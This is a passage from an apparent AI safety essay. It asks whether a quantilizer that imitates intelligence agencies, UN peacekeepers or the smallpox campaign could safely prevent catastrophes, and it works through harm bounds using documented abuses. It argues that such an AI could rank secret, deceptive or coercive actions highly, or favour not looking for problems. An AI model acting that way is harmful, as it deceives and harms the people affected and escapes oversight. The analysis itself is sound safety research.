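Even people who have read the same files can disagree about what worked. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and used waterboarding and other coercive techniques on some of them. In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a study of the programme. It found that the techniques were not an effective way to get intelligence and that several detainees had invented information under torture, according to The Irish Times' *US Senate Intelligence Committee torture report*. Six of the committee's seven Republicans dissented and said they had "no doubt" that the programme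 had saved lives, KEYT reported. The study cited 20 cases as evidence that the programme was ineffective, and the CIA disputed its account of 18, according to Time.

A designer who scored those 20 cases from the committee's account would rank coercive interrogation near the bottom. If the designer used the CIA's account, many of the same interrogations could rank near the top and survive a strict cut-off, so the designer can't use the cut-off to determine which account is right.

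Covert operations against foreign governments have left a clearer record, since many Cold War files are now open. Lindsay O'Rourke, a political scientist at Boston College, compiled a dataset of 64 covert American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989. War on the Rocks (2019) reported that more than 60% of them failed and most did not stay covert. SoBrief's summary of her book gives success rates of 39% for covert attempts and 66% for overt ones, but only a handful were overt. The easy covert successes tended to come in weak countries that mattered least strategically, such as Guatemala. Reviewers for ISSF praised the book's empirical rigour.

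Most such operations would rank lower if their scores reflected these failure rates. Scoring them as if they would succeed would favour attempts against the most dangerous governments, which covert methods are probably least likely to topple.

### Harm that the score misses

In July 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban seized on the news to discredit vaccines and vaccinators. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, measured the effect by comparing children of different ages across districts. If the disclosure mattered, vaccination should have fallen most among children due for vaccines after the news broke, in districts where people were most inclined to believe the Taliban. They used support for Islamist parties as a proxy for that inclination. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to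 39% in districts with more support for those parties, relative to districts with less. The fall was larger for girls than for boys, according to Medical Xpress (2021).

The estimate depends on the assumption that vaccination in the two kinds of district would otherwise have followed the same trend, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The direction makes sense because parents had just learned that one vaccination campaign really had been a trick.

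An official in 2011 could easily have given the ruse a high score, since it might have located the most wanted man in the world without anyone having to be hurt. The harm came later, to children with no connection to bin Laden, and only because the secret came out. An agency that expects to keep its secrets will count such harm as zero. Judging by O'Rourke's data, that is a poor assumption, at least for regime change. For an agent that also has to stop epidemics, the ruse could even increase catastrophic risk by making people distrust vaccinators.

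Secrecy also raises an action's score, because people who don't know they are being deceived can't evade the operation, go to court or call a journalist. A quantilizer would therefore often rank the secret version of an action above the open one.

From 1956 to 1971, the FBI secretly disrupted groups it considered a threat to the social order through a programme called COINTELPRO. Its targets included the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the movement against the Vietnam War, and elected officials. In 1964 the FBI also sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he read as urging him to kill himself. The Justice Department counted 3,247 operations proposed by FBI offices, of which the bureau carried out 2,370 and recorded a known result for 527. A Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the programme in the mid-1970s as part of a wider inquiry into American intelligence.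 Its staff interviewed some 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents, according to a history published by the U.S. Senate.

The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) lists the programme's purposes as protecting national security, preventing violence, and maintaining the existing social and political order. A catastrophe-prevention score would measure something close to the first two. Officials who believed a protest movement would end in bloodshed would have given high scores to breaking it up, and the score would have left out the people who stopped marching or speaking.

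The committee also found, in *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), that the agencies had investigated many Americans whom nobody suspected of a crime. Anyone who has to find plotters before they act will investigate some such people, and this is part of the coverage that makes the agencies attractive as a source.

The committee's separate report on assassinations described at least eight CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro between 1960 and 1965, all of which failed. Officials at the time thought success would remove a Soviet ally close to Florida, so a plot could have scored well on any measure of threats stopped. But the plots may have helped create a far larger threat. Fear of American attack was probably one reason Cuba accepted Soviet nuclear missiles in 1962, and the crisis over those missiles was one of the closest approaches to nuclear war. The plots were only part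 of what Cuba feared, and nobody can say how much they contributed.

### Wrongful detention at two cut-offs

The CIA's detention programme is a rare case in this field where there is a count of both harmful actions and all actions of the same kind. The Senate study found that the agency had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of them wrongfully. These figures cover everyone known to have been in CIA custody between 2002 and 2008, but not people whom the CIA watched or chose not to seize. The proportion is therefore the harmful share of detentions, not of the agency's work as a whole.

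That makes h = 26/119, or about 22%. The harmful-share bound is h/q, so at q = 0.5, up to 44% of the quantilizer's detentions could be wrongful. Once q falls to about 0.22, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything. At q = 0.1, the formula gives 218%, so all of the detentions could be wrongful.

Counting only wrongful detentions also leaves out harm to people whom the CIA had grounds to hold. According to PBS's *The CIA Torture Report*, 39 detainees went through what the agency called enhanced interrogation. Some of them may also have been among the 26 wrongfully detained, so if 26 is the right count, between 39 and 65 people suffered at least one of the two harms.

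| What counts as harm | Detainees, out of 119 | h | Most that could be harmful at q = 0.5 | At q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful detention | 26 | 22% | 44% | 100% |
| Enhanced interrogation | 39 | 33% | 66% | 100% |
| Either | 39 to 65 | 33% to 55% | 66% to 100% | 100% |

These figures are upper limits, and the true share depends on where the harmful detentions rank. The agent has to decide while a man is still only a suspect, so it can score his detention only by the risk it expects to remove. Scoring by the risk actually removed would give zero for jailing an innocent man and exclude most wrongful detentions. Suppose a suspect has a 1% chance of being a plotter, detaining him would certainly stop the plot, and watching him would stop it half the time. Detention then scores twice as high as surveillance, even though 99 out of 100 people detained on such evidence would be innocent.

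The same score gives no reason to release anyone. Most of the 26 stayed in custody for months after the CIA had decided it should release them, according to McBride (2014) of Human Rights First. Releasing a man who is almost certainly innocent removes no risk and might add a little, so keeping him will always score at least as well. Other wrongful detentions were not mistakes. PBS describes an intellectually disabled man whom the CIA held solely to make a relative provide information. If the relative talked, that detention would have scored well because the agency was willing to use an innocent person.

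Counting everything the CIA does, including the reports that most of its staff may spend their days reading and writing, would lower h but leave a risk at strict cut-offs. If detentions were one in a thousand of the agency's actions, wrongful detentions would be about 0.02% of the total, and the bound at q = 0.1 would be only 0.2%. But if detentions score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would choose nothing else, and 22% of its actions would be wrongful detentions. Adding milder actors to the base distribution also lowers h and has the same weakness.

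### Estimating harm from a secret record

Outsiders lack even the two numbers in that calculation for most of what intelligence agencies do, because the record is secret. The part that becomes public is unrepresentative. Scandals come out through leaks, lawsuits and inquiries, while successes often stay secret because publishing them would expose an informant or a method that still works. An investigator who took the public record as typical would therefore overestimate the share of actions that are harmful.

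Undiscovered abuses bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose an agency took 10,000 actions and the public knows of 100 harmful ones. If half of all harmful actions come to light, there were 200, so h is 2%, which allows q = 0.4 at the 5% tolerance used earlier. If only one in twenty comes to light, there were 2,000, so h is 20%, and even q = 1 would give four times the tolerated rate of harm. The 100 known harmful actions are consistent with both cases, and the total number of actions is usually secret too.

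The cost bound is even harder to apply because it requires the average hidden cost, which a few extreme operations can dominate. One covert action that makes nuclear war more likely may outweigh thousands of illegal wiretaps. Such cases are too rare to estimate from a sample, and the agency may never learn how close it came to causing a war.

If a government gave the designers access to the secret files, they would see the quiet successes and some of the hidden abuses, but the agencies wrote those files themselves. CIA leaders told officials that the detention programme had held 98 people, when the agency's own records pointed to at least 119. Shalby (2014), in *CIA lost track of number of detainees*, reported that the CIA kept such poor records that it could not determine how many people it had detained. The agency also destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations in 2005. Senate investigators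 with access to millions of pages needed about five years to study this one programme, and the CIA still rejected many of their conclusions.

Without such access, designers might train an imitation model on public sources such as memoirs, trials and exposés. The model would probably be more dramatic and more abusive than a real agency on an ordinary day. It would also lack whatever agencies have managed to hide, so designers could not simply correct it in one direction.

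### Oversight since the 1970s

Defenders of the agencies reply that a sample weighted towards COINTELPRO and the Castro plots describes institutions that no longer exist. After the Church Committee, both houses of Congress set up permanent intelligence committees, and President Gerald Ford banned political assassination. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a court where the government must generally show probable cause that a target is a foreign power or its agent. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American intelligence, describes the present system as "rigorous" and "multi-layered" in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding National Security Authorities Calendar Year 2025*.

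Recent numbers partly support this reply. Section 702 collection includes Americans' communications with foreign targets, and the FBI can search it for an American's messages without a warrant. In 2024 Congress made 56 changes to the law, according to CyberScoop, and wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for these searches into it. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to the government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. ODNI called the 2025 increase slight, although it was about a third.

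The 94% overall fall means that the FBI intruded on far fewer Americans, but it doesn't establish whether h fell, because h is the proportion of searches that are harmful. The remaining searches are better on average if agents gave up careless ones first, but h may be unchanged if they simply searched less. CyberScoop noted that supporters and critics of the law disagreed about how to interpret the numbers.

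Defenders also deny that a search without a warrant is an abuse. A commentary from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law compares talk of "warrantless" surveillance to complaints about an unlicensed microwave oven, since no law requires a licence for one. If that is right, a designer who counted every such search as harmful would overstate h enormously. But legality is a poor test of hidden harm, because a lawful search can still frighten people out of speaking freely, and the bound would cover that harm too.

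The detention programme is harder to reconcile with the defenders' account. It began a quarter-century after the Church Committee's reforms, with the committees and the court in place. According to KEYT's figures, the CIA captured 113 of the 119 detainees between 2002 and 2004, soon after the September 2001 attacks, when officials expected more. So the share of an agency's actions that is harmful can change quickly with how frightened its officials are. Samples from calm years would miss this, but the catastrophe-prevention role would consist largely of emergencies.

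Some of the oversight has also weakened since 2025. President Trump fired two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which made the findings on telephone records. That left one member, too few to open or close a project, according to The Record. A district court ruled the firings unlawful in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the ruling while the government appealed. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that presidents can fire members of independent agencies at will, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. By November the appeals court had not decided the board's case, and James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was urging it to protect the board.

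Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it. Collection has continued because the surveillance court had approved another year of it in March. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that this approval lasts until 17 March 2027. After that, according to the Congressional Research Service, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target unless Congress acts. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Mike Rounds wants to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act before then, because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defence bill to renew Section 702 and want the FBI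 to get a warrant before it searches for an American's messages.

Supporters of renewing Section 702 think delay is dangerous. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warning that losing it would increase the risk to American forces. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration has misused the law and is illegally hiding a court opinion that criticised it. Outsiders can't check this charge without reading the opinion, so for now the charge can't help anyone estimate h.

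The warrant rule would protect only Americans, even if Congress passed it. Section 702 targets foreigners abroad, and an agency could still search their messages without a warrant. The vaccination ruse, the Castro plots and the secret prisons also mainly affected foreigners. Nearly everyone is a foreigner to any one intelligence agency, so a quantilizer that copied such an agency in a worldwide role would treat most people as the agency treats foreigners, whom its country's laws protect least.

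## United Nations peacekeepers

Peacekeepers work almost entirely among foreigners, and much of their job is to protect those people. The UN Security Council sends soldiers, police and civilians from dozens of countries into foreign wars, usually with the agreement of the government there. Their three principles are consent of the parties, impartiality, and no use of force except to defend the mission or its mandate. They try to stop the fighting rather than win it. A base distribution drawn from their work should therefore contain few of the plots and deceptions that make intelligence agencies dangerous to copy.

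Their record is also fairly open. The UN publishes mandates, budgets and maps of where its troops are, and political scientists have used these to measure what the troops achieve.

### Evidence that peacekeeping works

Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013), in *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, studied African civil wars from 1991 to 2008. Their data covered 36 conflicts, 12 of which had UN missions, according to Shannon's guest post for the journal. They compared the number of UN troops and police in place each month with the number of civilians the combatants killed. Earlier research had often treated all missions as alike, although some had 30,000 armed personnel and others only a few unarmed observers. Combatants killed far fewer civilians where the UN had several thousand troops and several hundred police.

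The same authors later studied deaths in battle. In their account for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, they estimate that a civil war with no UN troops produces almost 22 combat deaths a month, and one with 10,000 UN troops about six. Page Fortna, a political scientist at Columbia University, found that after the fighting stops, peacekeeping halves the risk of a return to war. Peacekeepers can do this without much shooting. In an interview with Legatis (2011), in *Q&A*, Fortna said that they make going back to war less worthwhile and calm each side's fears about what the other intends.

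The UN doesn't assign peacekeepers to wars at random, so these comparisons could mislead. Its missions will look more effective than they are if it picks wars that are already winding down, and less effective if it picks the worst wars. Other conditions also change during a mission. Attacks on civilians in Sierra Leone fell to less than a seventh of their earlier rate after a large UN force arrived. But ACLED, which collects data on conflicts, notes that British troops outside UN command intervened at about the same time and that the rebels lost their Liberian funding. Another scholar, Kocher, also criticized the 2013 study in a re-analysis, and its authors replied.

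Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the literature in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and concluded that the link between the two is strong despite well-known problems. They want researchers to move on from asking whether peacekeeping works to asking which practices, mandates and mixes of personnel make it work. Studies of different outcomes find effects in the same direction, so that direction is probably right, though the size of the effect is debatable.

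For a quantilizer, the unanswered question of which practices save lives matters more than the size of the effect. The Security Council and the governments that supply troops decide how large a mission is, and the UN has launched only about 70 missions since 1948, far too few for a strict cut-off. The people inside a mission make many more decisions, but a correlation between troop numbers and deaths doesn't show which of those decisions saved anyone.

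Hultman and Corsant-Colat (2025), in *Being Present Where It Counts*, study something closer to individual decisions. They divided African countries with UN missions into squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres. For each month from 2012 to 2022, they checked where civilians had recently died and where the mission set up a base or added troops. Missions were more likely to reinforce squares where attacks had been worse, but they reinforced a square only 398 times, probably far less often than threats grew. At q = 0.1, a quantilizer would choose among about 40 such decisions. The data also can't show whether the extra troops then went on patrol or stayed in camp.

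### Attacks that missions did not stop

In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, cabled New York that an informant had described hidden weapons and preparations to kill Tutsi. He planned to seize the weapons within 36 hours. His superiors told him not to, because they thought a raid went beyond his mandate. The genocide began in April. After soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its contingent and the Security Council cut the force from about 2,500 to 270. Around 800,000 people died in a hundred days. The few hundred peacekeepers who remained protected thousands of people in Kigali, mostly by standing at the entrances to the places where they sheltered.

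The raid Dallaire proposed is the sort of action the catastrophe-prevention role needs, but it would appear only in a list of what peacekeeping commanders proposed, not in a list of what peacekeepers did. Designers could sample proposals instead of actions, but the sample would then also include bad ideas that superiors rejected. For the FBI, it would add 877 COINTELPRO operations that field offices suggested and headquarters never carried out.

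At Srebrenica in Bosnia, which the Security Council had declared a safe area, the mandate was less of an obstacle. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Resolution 836 let the UN force, acting in self-defence, respond with force to bombardments of the safe areas or armed incursions into them. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb troops overran the town. They took Dutch peacekeepers hostage and killed more than 8,000 Bosniaks, according to *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians*. The Dutch were few and lightly armed, and the air support they requested came late and did little.

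These are the two most notorious failures, so they can't show how often missions fail. *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014), by the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services, covers 507 attacks on civilians described in the Secretary-General's reports between 2010 and 2013. Missions reported an immediate response to 101 of them, or 20%. The rate ranged from 68% in Abyei, a small territory disputed by Sudan and South Sudan, to under 10% in Haiti and South Sudan. In the ten deadliest attacks, each killing at least 100 people, no mission reported doing anything until afterwards.

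In most of the 507 cases, no peacekeepers were present. Those who were present almost never used force, and only four missions said they had ever fired a warning shot. Governments that supplied troops often gave them private orders not to fight, and field commanders called their capitals for advice when a UN general told them to move. Soldiers also feared a court martial if they shot the wrong person, but nobody faced a penalty for failing to act. The inspectors knew of no mission that had told the Security Council that a unit had disobeyed its force commander, so anyone who reconstructs γ from official reports will miss the refusals.

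The UN's peacekeeping department objected that the inspectors had reduced protection to the use of force and ignored the host government's responsibility, according to the International Peace Institute's *OIOS Factsheet* (2020). The department had a point, because a list of incidents includes a mission's failures but omits most of its successes, which are attacks that patrols deterred. This also explains how missions can save many lives, as the statistical studies suggest, and still do nothing in response to four out of five attacks.

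The inspectors used a broader measure in their *Inspection of the performance of missions' operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (2018), counting responses of any kind, at any time, by four of the five largest protection missions from 2014 to 2017. Missions reported responding to 62% of incidents, but 64% of those responses came after the event and only 12% before it. The International Peace Institute reports that a mission's capability and its distance from the attack made little or no difference to whether it responded, which weakens the usual excuse that missions lack resources. Missions responded more often when they knew beforehand where the threat was.

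### When effective actions are scarcer than the cut-off

Ranking should discard inaction, but a quantilizer always keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, even if less than q of it is effective. Suppose a share e of base actions is effective and all of them rank above the useless ones. If q is larger than e, useless actions make up 1 − e/q of the quantilizer's choices.

The next table applies this to the inspectors' figures, on the generous assumption that every reported response was effective. The second row counts only responses made before an attack, which are 12% of 62%, or about 7% of incidents. The figures in the third row are invented.

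| Share of base actions that are effective | Useless choices at q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (immediate response) | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7% (response before the attack) | 85% | 63% | 26% | 0 |
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 80% |

A stricter cut-off (a smaller q) leaves fewer useless choices but raises the upper bound on the share of harmful ones. To eliminate useless choices, q must be no larger than e. To guarantee that at most a share t of choices is harmful, q must be at least h/t. Both are possible only if h is at most t × e. With the 5% tolerance used earlier, any reference actor must take at least 20 effective actions for each harmful one. If 7% of peacekeepers' actions are effective, no more than about one in 270 can be harmful.

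Averages over all incidents are probably too favourable here, because a quantilizer facing a massacre should draw on what peacekeepers do during massacres. In the ten worst massacres of those years, peacekeepers reported doing nothing until the killing was over. That makes e zero, so no choice of cut-off helps.

Some peacekeeping missions offer better examples to copy. In December 2011 about 8,000 armed young men marched on the town of Pibor in South Sudan after destroying a neighbouring town. The UN mission, alongside the national army, moved armoured vehicles into their path to turn them back. In 2013 the Security Council gave the mission in Congo a brigade with orders to carry out "targeted offensive operations" against armed groups. The mission told the M23 rebels to disarm or face force, and they surrendered that year. The inspectors took this as evidence that a clear mandate changes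 behaviour more than anything else does.

A designer could sample only that brigade, which would raise e considerably. But the sample would be small, and its soldiers had permission to attack, so it would lose some of the restraint that made peacekeepers attractive. M23 also took up arms again in 2021, so an action that looked like a complete success in 2013 would score lower now.

### Cholera and sexual abuse

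In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti, where nobody had recorded a case for at least a century. Sewage from a camp of newly arrived Nepalese peacekeepers had almost certainly carried it into a tributary of the country's main river. By 2019 about 820,000 people had fallen ill and nearly 10,000 had died. The UN rejected the victims' claims for compensation in 2013, and American courts upheld its immunity from lawsuits. In December 2016 Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, apologised for not doing enough about the outbreak. He announced a plan to raise $400 million, but governments gave only a small part of it.

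The mission was in Haiti to restore order, and its measures of success did not include the water supply. UN officials chose to send a battalion, and other people failed to test the soldiers or check the plumbing, but nobody chose to infect the country. An investigator looking for harmful decisions by the UN would find only a deployment order, which looked like hundreds of others that did no harm.

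In principle the cost bound covers this, because an action's hidden cost includes all its consequences, whether they come from malice or faulty plumbing. But the bound applies only if the order is carried out about as carefully as it was for the UN. The hidden cost is also hard to estimate in practice. Suppose one deployment in 2,000 starts an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. The average hidden cost is then five deaths per deployment, and at q = 0.1 the bound allows 50. An investigator who examined 200 deployments would have a 90% chance of finding no epidemic, and so would probably estimate the hidden cost at zero.

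Sexual abuse by peacekeepers is more frequent and much better documented. The UN recorded 51 allegations of sexual exploitation and abuse in its peacekeeping and political missions in 2025, the fewest since 2007, according to its *Special measures for protection from sexual exploitation and sexual abuse* (2026). The allegations involved 57 victims, at least 13 of them children. Of the 51 allegations, 26 were against soldiers, 17 against civilian staff, and the rest against police and other government-provided personnel. The missions in Congo and the Central African Republic accounted for 44.

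A year earlier there had been 102 allegations and 125 victims. WHQR's *Sexual misconduct allegations in UN missions topped 100 in 2024* (2025) reported that in 65 of those cases, women who said they had been raped had given birth and wanted child support. The halving may reflect better prevention, but the United Nations also points to shrinking missions, closures and possible under-reporting. Reports from Congo to UN investigators fell by more than 70%, and the UN doesn't know how much of that drop is due to the fighting there.

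Victims rarely get justice. Since 2008 the United Nations has referred 47 cases to governments for possible prosecution, and one has ended in a conviction. Governments have sent back no information on nearly 60% of the 47 cases. About 500 of some 800 paternity and child support claims since 2006 remain unresolved, according to Xinhua's *UN adds new accountability measures as 500 peacekeeper paternity claims remain unresolved* (2026).

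Whether a quantilizer would reproduce this abuse depends on whose decisions it copies. In a base distribution of individual acts, a soldier's abuse of a child ranks at the bottom with idleness because it removes no risk, and any reasonably strict cut-off discards it. But if the distribution consists of decisions made at headquarters, the abuse is a side effect of sending troops rather than an action to be ranked, and sending troops scores well.

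Tolerating abuse can also score well, because the UN has no army and depends on governments that may withdraw their soldiers if it presses them. Haiti is a current example, although the force there is authorised by the Security Council and not run by the UN. In July 2026, a group of UN human rights experts wrote to Sri Lanka about allegations that it was sending troops without proper screening or adequate accountability for past abuses, including sexual violence on earlier deployments. The planned contingent is 1,132 strong, according to the letter, published by the UN's human rights office, OHCHR (2026). That is a fifth of the force's authorised size, so a score that measures gang violence would favour accepting all of them.

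Peacekeepers sometimes kill civilians on purpose. Khadka (2025), in *Why Protectors Become Predators?*, tests two explanations for such killings by African Union troops in Somalia, revenge for attacks on comrades and a show of force. Revenge would rank low because it achieves nothing for a mission, but a show of force could rank near the top if it frightened a district into obedience.

### What consent does to the record

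Peacekeepers go where governments let them, and they usually leave when told to. In May 1967 Egypt asked the UN force on its border with Israel to withdraw. It did, and war broke out within three weeks. In June 2024 the UN mission in Congo left the province of South Kivu at the government's request, as Hultman and Corsant-Colat note. M23 rebels captured the provincial capital the following February. A few weeks earlier, they had taken Goma while peacekeepers were still stationed there, so keeping peacekeepers in South Kivu might not have saved it.

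Consent also affects what missions do while they stay. An earlier study that Hultman and Corsant-Colat describe found that UN bases in Africa reduced nearby killings by rebels but not by government forces. In Hultman and Corsant-Colat's own data, missions reinforced areas that government forces had attacked, but less consistently than areas that rebels had attacked. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services found that missions considered it unrealistic to use force against the host state's troops, even where the mandate allowed it. The office knew of one case in which peacekeepers had deterred members of a national security force.

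The effectiveness studies cover cases where a government, and often its opponents, agreed to accept peacekeepers. That agreement may itself be a sign that the parties are ready to stop fighting. The political scientists Michael Gilligan and Stephen Stedman found that the UN tends to go to deadlier wars, which counts against the idea that it picks easy ones. But they also found that it is less likely to enter countries with large armies. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a mission, and none has ever had one on its own territory.

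These estimates can't be extended to placing peacekeepers between two nuclear powers that have refused them. If 10,000 troops cut battle deaths by almost three-quarters in African civil wars, the same formula would give that action a high score, but the score would be worthless, and the attempt might start the war it was meant to prevent. The base distribution offers some protection because peacekeepers don't force their way into strong states, so γ gives the action almost no probability. But this also leaves the quantilizer with nothing useful to do about the first-strike danger that Bostrom describes.

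The Suez crisis of 1956 comes closest to being an exception. The first armed UN peacekeeping force supervised the withdrawal of British, French and Israeli troops from Egypt, even though Britain and France were permanent members with large armies and had vetoed earlier resolutions on the crisis. They left mainly because the United States threatened the pound and refused to help with oil, and no outside power could have put the same pressure on the United States.

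## The campaign that eradicated smallpox

The campaign against smallpox is the closest anyone has come to completing a task in the catastrophe-prevention role. The disease killed about 30% of the people who caught it. Small (2011), in *Smallpox*, estimates that it killed more than half a billion people in its last hundred years, though other estimates are nearer 300 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted eradication as a goal in 1959 and stepped up the effort in 1967. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital worker in Somalia in 1977, and independent experts certified its eradication in December 1979.

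The fullest account is the WHO's official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988), by Frank Fenner, Donald Henderson and three colleagues. Henderson ran the campaign from Geneva for most of its final decade, so the book is probably more reliable about the campaign's methods than about any misconduct.

### Surveillance and ring vaccination

The original plan was to vaccinate nearly everyone. Mass vaccination helped clear smallpox from much of the world, but in South Asia vaccinators kept reaching the same people, such as schoolchildren, and missing others. The alternative, ring vaccination, was to find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. An Indian doctor defended it to a sceptical state minister by saying that when a house in his village caught fire, people put water on that house and not on all the others.

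By 1975 a typical operation in India went as follows.

1. Health workers went from house to house with a picture of a smallpox patient and asked whether anyone had seen a similar rash. Whoever reported a new outbreak got 100 rupees, at a time when some labourers earned 10 rupees a day or less.
2. A team confined the patient at home under four guards, who worked in pairs, and brought food so that the family had no need to go out.
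3. The team listed the residents by name and vaccinated the whole village within two or three days, then everyone else within a mile.
4. Other workers searched every house within ten miles. Investigators also looked for whoever had infected the first patient, which often led them to an outbreak that nobody had reported.
5. Vaccinators stayed in the village for up to six weeks after the last case.

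Each operation cost about $2,700, according to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*. A national search took more than 100,000 workers. India recorded 188,003 cases in 1974. Its known outbreaks fell from 8,664 at the end of May that year to 285 by the end of December, and its last locally acquired case came in May 1975. The book's chapter on *Bangladesh* describes Asia's last patient, a three-year-old girl who fell ill in October 1975.

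A quantilizer would have plenty of decisions to draw from. The history gives detection times for 6,535 Indian outbreaks in the first half of 1974 alone, and setting q = 0.01 would still leave about 65 of them.

The WHO could not order any of this. *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* (Bhattacharya, 2008) describes regional offices that questioned instructions from Geneva and foreign staff who needed a government's permission to enter and work in a country. In India the campaign relied on the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, to bring state governments into line, but Bhattacharya found from unpublished letters that her support was inconsistent. In 1974 India's most senior health official advised the state of Bihar to pull staff out of infected areas and return to mass vaccination, and the federal health minister had to fly there to get this reversed. Other people could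 therefore stop the campaign, as they could the regulators and peacekeepers.

### Scores that reward not looking

The campaign's staff learned that the obvious measure of success, the number of reported cases, can mislead, because better searching finds more cases. When Brazil began serious surveillance in 1969, its count rose to the highest in almost a decade, then fell to zero in less than a year. A quantilizer that scored actions by the immediate fall in reported cases would have avoided searching.

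Pressure on officials also distorted reporting. Bangladesh's health secretary made senior staff pledge to resign if smallpox appeared after a certain date, which led people to suppress reports. After India's first big search, supervisors said they had covered 90% of villages, but separate teams found they had covered less than half.

The managers responded by sending independent teams to recheck 5% to 20% of places after each search. They also counted active outbreaks instead of cases, and judged containment by whether anyone fell ill more than 20 days after it began. No intelligence agency or peacekeeping mission has had a measure as hard to fake. In India, 25% to 30% of outbreaks had such late cases in 1974, but only 5% did in 1975.

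### Vaccination by force

Some people refused the vaccine, and some teams then used force. In *Intimidation, coercion and resistance in the final stages of the South Asian Smallpox Eradication Campaign*, Greenough (1995) reviewed episodes between 1973 and 1975 in which American doctors working for the WHO intimidated local health officials and coerced villagers. He concluded that these tactics contained the disease in the short run but caused resentment and may have turned people against later vaccination campaigns.

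In June 1975 Bruce Weniger, a young American trainee in Bangladesh, and a colleague went to a village to vaccinate people by force. The village had no active cases and had resisted its vaccinators. Weniger wrote in his journal, which he read aloud decades later in Global Health Chronicles' *Bruce Weniger* (2008), that forced vaccination "was becoming standard procedure". When one man locked himself in his house, Weniger threatened to break down the door. Inside he found the man terrified and clutching his child, and the team vaccinated them both.

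A month earlier, a supervisor in Bihar reported that his team had climbed over a family's compound walls and "forcibly inoculated" everyone they found. The family later hid a four-month-old baby who had been away, and the baby developed smallpox.

Historians disagree about how often the campaign used force. Bhattacharya calls it an exception, but he also found letters in which officials planned forcible vaccination with politicians, police and soldiers, and he says that almost everyone involved played down these links afterwards. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* agrees that coercion was not common, and *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a paper on lessons for malaria, describes public support as generally strong. But The India Forum's *Past and Present* says that at Pawapuri, a pilgrimage site in Bihar, over 1,000 volunteers kept watch and made sure that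 everyone submitted to vaccination, and that similar measures were repeated "over and over again" across India.

Nobody seems to have counted how often teams used force, and both sides could be right if they are comparing it to different totals. Containing a rural outbreak in 1975 meant vaccinating 4,000 to 5,000 people. Suppose that 50 of them refused and the team forced 40. Force would then account for about 1% of the vaccinations but 80% of the responses to a refusal. A quantilizer facing a refusal should draw on what teams did in that situation, so h would be 0.8, and the harmful-share bound would guarantee nothing at any q below 0.8.

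### Whether force was necessary

Weniger thought at the time that force was necessary to eradicate smallpox from its last stronghold. The argument for force is that one missed patient could start the disease again far away. In 1974, travellers from one industrial city, Jamshedpur, caused 300 outbreaks and at least 2,000 cases in 11 Indian states and Nepal.

However, an incomplete ring can still work. Suppose a patient would infect five people if nobody were immune, which is within the usual estimates for smallpox. If vaccination protects 90% of the patient's contacts, the patient infects 0.5 people on average, each of those infects 0.5 more, and the chain adds about one case (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on) before it dies out. A few scattered refusals would delay the end of an outbreak but rarely prevent it. The calculation underestimates the spread when the refusers live together, as they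 did at Pawapuri, where many pilgrims were Jains who objected to vaccination.

Teams also dealt with refusal in other ways. At Pawapuri they persuaded the principal Jain leader to recommend the vaccine, although they backed this up with a police cordon. Elsewhere they came back at night for people who worked during the day. In 1973 Stephen Jones, an American epidemiologist, wanted to house beggars who had smallpox, because they spread it from village to village and could not afford to stop begging. WHO administrators had rejected the idea, but he rented a house anyway and bought rice and a broom for one family. Two of his superiors decided to pay the 1,800-rupee bill themselves. The WHO later adopted the practice, and hundreds of families stayed put.

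By September 1973, simpler methods had ended smallpox in all but five countries, though those five were probably the hardest. Force was most likely unnecessary for eradication in most places where teams used it, though it may have saved weeks in some. This is only a guess, because no one compared similar villages with and without force.

### What ranking would do with forced vaccination

If actions are scored by the number of outbreaks closed, a quantilizer would discard some of the coercion. Weniger's visit would score zero because the village had no outbreak. The climb over the compound walls in Bihar would score poorly because a case followed anyway.

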